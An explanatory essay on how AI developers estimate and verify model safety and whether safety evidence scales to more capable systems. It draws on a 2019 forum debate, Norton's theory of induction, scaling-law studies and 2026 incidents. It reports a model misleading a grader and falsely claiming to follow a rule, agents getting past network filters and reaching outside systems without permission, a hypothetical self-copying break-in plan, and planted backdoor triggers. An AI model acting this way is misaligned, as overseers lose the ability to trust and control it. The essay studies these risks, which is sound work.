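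Anthropic gives its verdict in words rather than numbers. This avoids false precision, but one reader might take "very low" to mean 1% and another one in a million, and nobody could later score it as a forecast. A useful compromise is to quantify the parts that researchers can test, such as the share of planted flaws that each method finds. Anthropic publishes some of these figures, which readers can use to work out how much the verdict depends on detection.

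### Who checks the claim?

A developer's published detection rates are most useful if someone else can confirm them, but outside confirmation seems to be unusual in AI safety research. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie looked for an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the paper's central claim, and found that none of the papers cited one. Nine of the ten did discuss remaining risks or uncertainty substantively.

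The sample is very small, so the 95% confidence interval for independent verification is wide, from 0% to 27.8%. Navaie, who was proposing a code of practice that requires such verification, classified all the papers alone. A larger study with a second person classifying the papers is under way. The measure might also miss checks that other researchers carried out after a paper appeared.

Mythos Preview received more outside scrutiny than those papers did, from AISI and METR among others. Andon Labs, a company that tests models in business simulations, found that an early version competed much more aggressively than other Claude models. But Anthropic did not give Andon Labs access to the final version, and says it regrets this. AISI also tested pre-release versions. Outsiders' findings about an early version are good evidence about the final one only if later training did not change the behaviour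 they observed, and Anthropic had changed the training to reduce reckless actions.

Anthropic's own checks also involve a possible conflict of interest, because Claude models scored much of the evidence and Mythos Preview scored some of its own investigations. If the scorers systematically missed the same kind of misbehaviour, more investigations would not reveal it. Anthropic considers collusion unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some picked at random, and found few important cases that the scorers had missed.

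Anthropic also published much that weakens its own case, including the audit that failed and the errors in its training and monitoring. It says these errors do not pose a serious risk with Mythos Preview, but that the same standard of work would not be good enough for much more capable models. This candour makes it less likely that the company is hiding a serious problem, but does not reduce the chance that it has missed one.

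An outside assessor could train several models to misbehave in ways Anthropic did not know about, mix them with sound models and ask the company to identify the flawed ones. The share of flawed models it caught would be an independent estimate of its detection probability, and the share of sound models it wrongly flagged would estimate its false-alarm rate.

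## Whether evidence from today's systems carries over to more powerful ones

An audit that catches flaws in today's models at a known rate may not work as well on much more capable ones. The same doubt applies to failure rates and forecasts. Researchers debated this problem in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, where one participant separated the normative claim about proof from the empirical one. Developers have since gathered evidence that bears on several of the arguments.

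### Why behaviour might change

A participant expected behaviour to change abruptly at around human-level general intelligence, when a system can understand how people train it and what goals it has. Such a system could behave well just to get through training, which a model that knows nothing about its training cannot do. Good behaviour by many weak models would therefore be poor evidence about how a strong one would behave.

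Behaviour could also change abruptly while ability grows smoothly. The thread gives the example of an AI system that breaks into a computing centre, copies itself there and uses the extra computing power to break into better-protected ones. If the plan needs ten successful break-ins in a row and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 0.1% chance. That rises to 35% if each break-in has a 90% chance, and to 90% if each has a 99% chance. A system that avoids bad bets might not try the plan until it was likely to work, so its earlier restraint would not show that it was safe. One reply was that slightly weaker AI systems would already have attacked the easiest targets. Some systems might also take reckless gambles and fail, which would warn people.

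Proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what a designer really wants, may also become less reliable as systems grow more capable. Suppose a company trains an assistant to get high ratings from customers. The ratings are a good proxy for helpfulness while the assistant is weak and can raise them only by solving people's problems, but a more capable assistant may find that flattery works better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites research in which more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed measure of success while doing worse at the real task.

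A participant in the thread argued that nobody knows how to extrapolate from current AI systems to superintelligent ones without mathematical models, and that it will probably be too late to experiment once superintelligent systems exist. This participant wanted a theory that would let researchers prove a particular AI system is safe. Researchers would still have to check the theory's assumptions by other means, such as experiments and what we know of neuroscience and evolution.

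One sceptic also set different standards for arguments for and against switching a system on. A rough argument that the system is dangerous would be enough to keep it off, but an argument for switching it on would need a small set of assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together guarantee against catastrophe. Rudner used poison and belt buckles to show that more serious mistakes call for stronger evidence, and the sceptic's standard applies the same reasoning to extinction.

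### Confidence without proof

A participant on the other side replied that people can be confident of many things they cannot prove. For example, someone can be confident in her plan to catch a flight without having proof that it will work or having developed it by trial and error.

The same participant granted that proof may be necessary against an adversary who is searching for weaknesses. But other evidence can suggest that an AI system will not become an adversary. A system built by training would first have to learn that working against people benefits it, and the people training it might notice. Researchers could also ask what the system would do to pursue its goal if it had great power, or look inside it for signs that it checks whether it can deceive people. The participant admitted that this would require tools that did not exist in 2019. Anthropic now has an early version of such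 a tool, which detected Claude Mythos Preview's unwritten reasoning about how to mislead a grader.

A sceptic objected that nobody knows which principles explain why informal confidence is so often right. Without knowing them, we cannot tell whether the confidence is justified, or whether it will still be reliable about systems far more intelligent than we are. This gap in knowledge would also explain why people disagree so much about AI, because they start with different priors about how well informal reasoning works.

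### Bismuth and wax

The objection is a version of an old philosophical problem. David Hume asked what could justify induction, which draws conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Induction has worked well so far, but we have to use it again to conclude that it will keep working.

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that philosophers have been looking for the wrong kind of justification. He compares two inferences:

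- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do.

The two inferences have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. Norton concludes that "all induction is local," meaning that facts about the subject justify an inductive inference, and no universal rule does.

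The facts that license an induction need support too, and we usually learn them by induction from other facts. Norton accepts this regress as a normal part of giving reasons in science, and leaves open how it ends. He thinks it is less harmful than the regress that comes from trying to justify a general rule of induction, which would require an endless series of inductions about inductions.

On this view, the traveller does not need a general theory of informal confidence. Her confidence rests on facts about timetables, traffic and airports, and it is no longer justified if she hears that the airport staff are on strike. The sceptic's objection then becomes a more practical one about which facts we know.

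Norton also thinks his theory helps people control the risk of error. It is hard to judge how reliable the inference from "some" to "all" is in general, but much easier to check whether samples of an element are alike and to find exceptions such as sulphur, which has forms with different melting points.

Facts may not settle every dispute. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main controversies about induction depend on judgements about its proper standards and aims. Two people could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether to switch it on, if one demands much stronger evidence than the other.

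### Which facts would license the inference?

Suppose a model has never deleted a user's files without permission. If this is because its training rewarded it for asking first, and the next model will get the same training, we have some reason to expect the next model to ask too. But if the model has never deleted anything because it can't work out the command, its record is no evidence of how a successor that can will behave. Since the record could be identical in both cases, the developer has to know what caused the good behaviour to know whether it will carry over.

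People have sometimes known enough to predict what would happen in conditions nobody had experienced. A participant compared the danger from AI to physicists' worry, before the first nuclear test, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Experience with ordinary bombs could not have ruled this out, because those bombs never get hot enough. The physicists instead calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. They could rely on the calculation because they knew a good deal about how nuclei react and how hot gases radiate, and had reason to think the same laws would hold at the new temperatures.

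Nobody has a comparable theory of how language models behave. But researchers know of some regularities that hold as models get bigger, and have tested whether they predict what a larger model will do.

### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known test of this kind. OpenAI trained small versions of the model and used them to predict GPT-4's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They fitted the formula

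L = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants. The constant c is a floor that more computing cannot lower, and b is negative, so the loss falls towards the floor as C grows. The small models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate.

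A lower loss does not tell anyone what a model will be able to do, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short programs in the language Python. Here the pattern was in the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem:

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 2 for a small model and halves each time computing grows tenfold. A typical pass rate would then rise from 14% to 37%, then 61%, then 78%. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before training finished, using models with at most a thousandth of the computing. The prediction it published in detail was very accurate and four others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

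On another task, Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to fail. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth making. A woman who pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100 and loses still made a good bet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the task is tricky because the model first sees worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so it may learn to judge a bet by its result.

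The reversal was an improvement, but a trend in safety could reverse for the worse. Norton's theory suggests why loss was easier to predict. Researchers had already seen loss follow smooth curves over very wide ranges of model size and computing power, so they had a factual basis for extrapolating, much as chemists can generalize from one sample of an element because they know that its samples are alike. They had no such basis for Hindsight Neglect, where a larger model might be better both at calculating the value of a bet and at picking up the misleading pattern.

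The way researchers score a test can also hide a regular trend. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong answers. Suppose a model assigns the right answer a probability of 30%. It will choose that answer if it divides the other 70% equally among three wrong answers, but not if it assigns 40% to one of them. Even a perfect forecast of the right answer's probability is therefore not enough to predict the score.

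### Predicting behaviour from smaller models

OpenAI's researchers had the finished GPT-5.4 and could watch it reply to old conversations, so their forecasts of its misbehaviour did not involve this kind of extrapolation. Predicting a model's behaviour before anyone has trained it is much harder.

Canale collects findings on how various risks change with model size, and some risks grow while others shrink. Larger models have tended to be more sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear, but also better calibrated. Even within one series of models that read images, sycophancy about images rose from 72% to 95% as the models grew from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while errors from language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. "Alignment" seems to be a name for a mixture of properties that can change in different ways.

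Canale therefore measures each risk separately. He asks how much corrective training a model needs to reach a fixed safety target, and fits

training needed = a × N^α

where N is the model's size. If α is below 1, the training needed grows more slowly than the model. These are some of the results:

| What the training corrects | Estimate of α | Training needed for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
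| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times as much |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 3 times as much |
| Vulnerability of text classifiers to attack | 0.60 | 4 times as much |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 8 times as much |

The figures look fairly encouraging, though Canale counts the sycophancy result as undetermined. But for false answers and risky dispositions, the slope rose towards 1 among the larger models, so extending the average slope would probably be too optimistic.

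He also proves that we should expect this kind of error when the total burden is a sum of parts that grow at different rates. Suppose correcting common lapses takes 100 hours for a small model and ten times as long whenever models become 100 times larger. Correcting a subtler fault takes one hour for the small model, but a thousand times as long at each step. The total is 101 hours for the small model and 2,000 for the next size. Someone who extended that trend would expect about 40,000 hours for the size after that, but the true figure is just over a million. This is hard to foresee from the small model because the subtler fault accounts for only one of its 101 hours.

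In this single-author preprint, Canale tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters, mostly on simple questions with two possible answers. He makes no claim about the leading models.

Research on evaluation awareness shows how quickly a proposed scaling law can be called into question. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs of it in the internal activity of 15 models from four families. The signal grew with model size along a smooth curve, and the paper concluded that researchers could use the curve to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

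The following June, *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested the claim on 11 models from three families and found that it did not hold. In two of the families, the signal either rose and fell as models grew or was weaker in larger ones. One possible explanation is that pooling several families can produce a trend that none of them follows, for example if the largest models come from the family with the strongest signal. In August, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) still cited the 2025 result as a reason to think the problem is unlikely to recede.

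Even a reliable law about models recognising tests would not be enough to forecast deception, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In the June paper, internal signals and outward behaviour did not change together.

Larger models may also fail in less consistent ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

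error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose a model scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds in seven tries out of ten. Its average score falls short by 0.3, so its squared bias is 0.09. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is 70% of its total error of 0.30. If a model fails every time, all of its error is bias.

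Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted. In one model family with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more varied errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers predict that future AI failures will sometimes look like industrial accidents and are less likely to come from the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

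This is weak evidence against the sceptics' most frightening scenario. The measure is the share of a model's errors that are inconsistent, and a model that makes few errors could still consistently pursue a wrong goal in the rare cases that matter most. Most of the tests also had known right answers. If failures become more varied, they may be harder to learn from, because each one could look different from the last.

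### Do smaller failures come first?

A participant in the 2019 thread thought that before any failure bad enough to cause extinction, there would be less catastrophic ones with the same underlying cause, and that people would notice these, understand them and fix the problem.

Rohin Shah made a similar argument in his interview with AI Impacts that month. He expected AI to develop gradually, and thought researchers would correct the causes of failures instead of hiding the symptoms. His example was the large amount of research that followed when people noticed that AI systems could be unfair. He also thought that a misaligned AI that caused extinction would almost certainly have deceived people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI system in a less harmful deception first.

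Shah also suggested working in stages. Researchers could focus on systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as people, then ask those systems to help with the problems that come next. Evidence would have to carry over only one step at a time, but the steps may not be small, as the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview showed.

The sceptics doubted that every dangerous failure would first appear in a form people could survive. They also worried that people might misread a warning. An AI system could be far better than people at some tasks while failing at others we find easy, and those failures might make it look less dangerous than it was. Both sides recognised that much depends on whether developers fix the cause of a failure or only "apply a bandaid", as one participant put it.

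In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had accessed outside computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their work in response. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

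A similar failure followed within a month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of a report by OpenAI. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had used outside tools unsafely in internal tests.

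These events support part of the reply. Failures well short of catastrophe came first, people noticed them, and the companies gave up time and a product launch to deal with them. Shah was also right that lesser deceptions would come to light, since Anthropic caught Mythos Preview falsely claiming to have followed a rule. But developers may have missed other failures, so these cases don't show that a warning will precede every serious failure.

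The evidence that developers fix the causes is weaker. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone was 60% confident that OpenAI's changes over the summer had dealt with the cause of the earlier failures. She thought a similar failure within a month was 20% likely if the changes had worked and 60% likely if they hadn't. After the September failure, her confidence should fall to about 33%. It should fall less if that failure had a different cause, but then people would be fixing one cause after another, and would need to find each before it did serious harm.

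One of Canale's experiments shows how much it helps to know the cause of a misbehaviour. He trained models of five sizes to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appeared. When the corrective training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the misbehaviour. General safety training without the trigger failed to remove the misbehaviour at four of the five sizes.

A developer who thinks she has found the cause of a failure could test her explanation similarly. She could train models of increasing size, some with the suspected cause and some without it, and predict beforehand which will fail. If she is right at every size, she has better reason to expect that removing the cause will prevent the failure in the next model than if the failure had simply stopped appearing in her tests.
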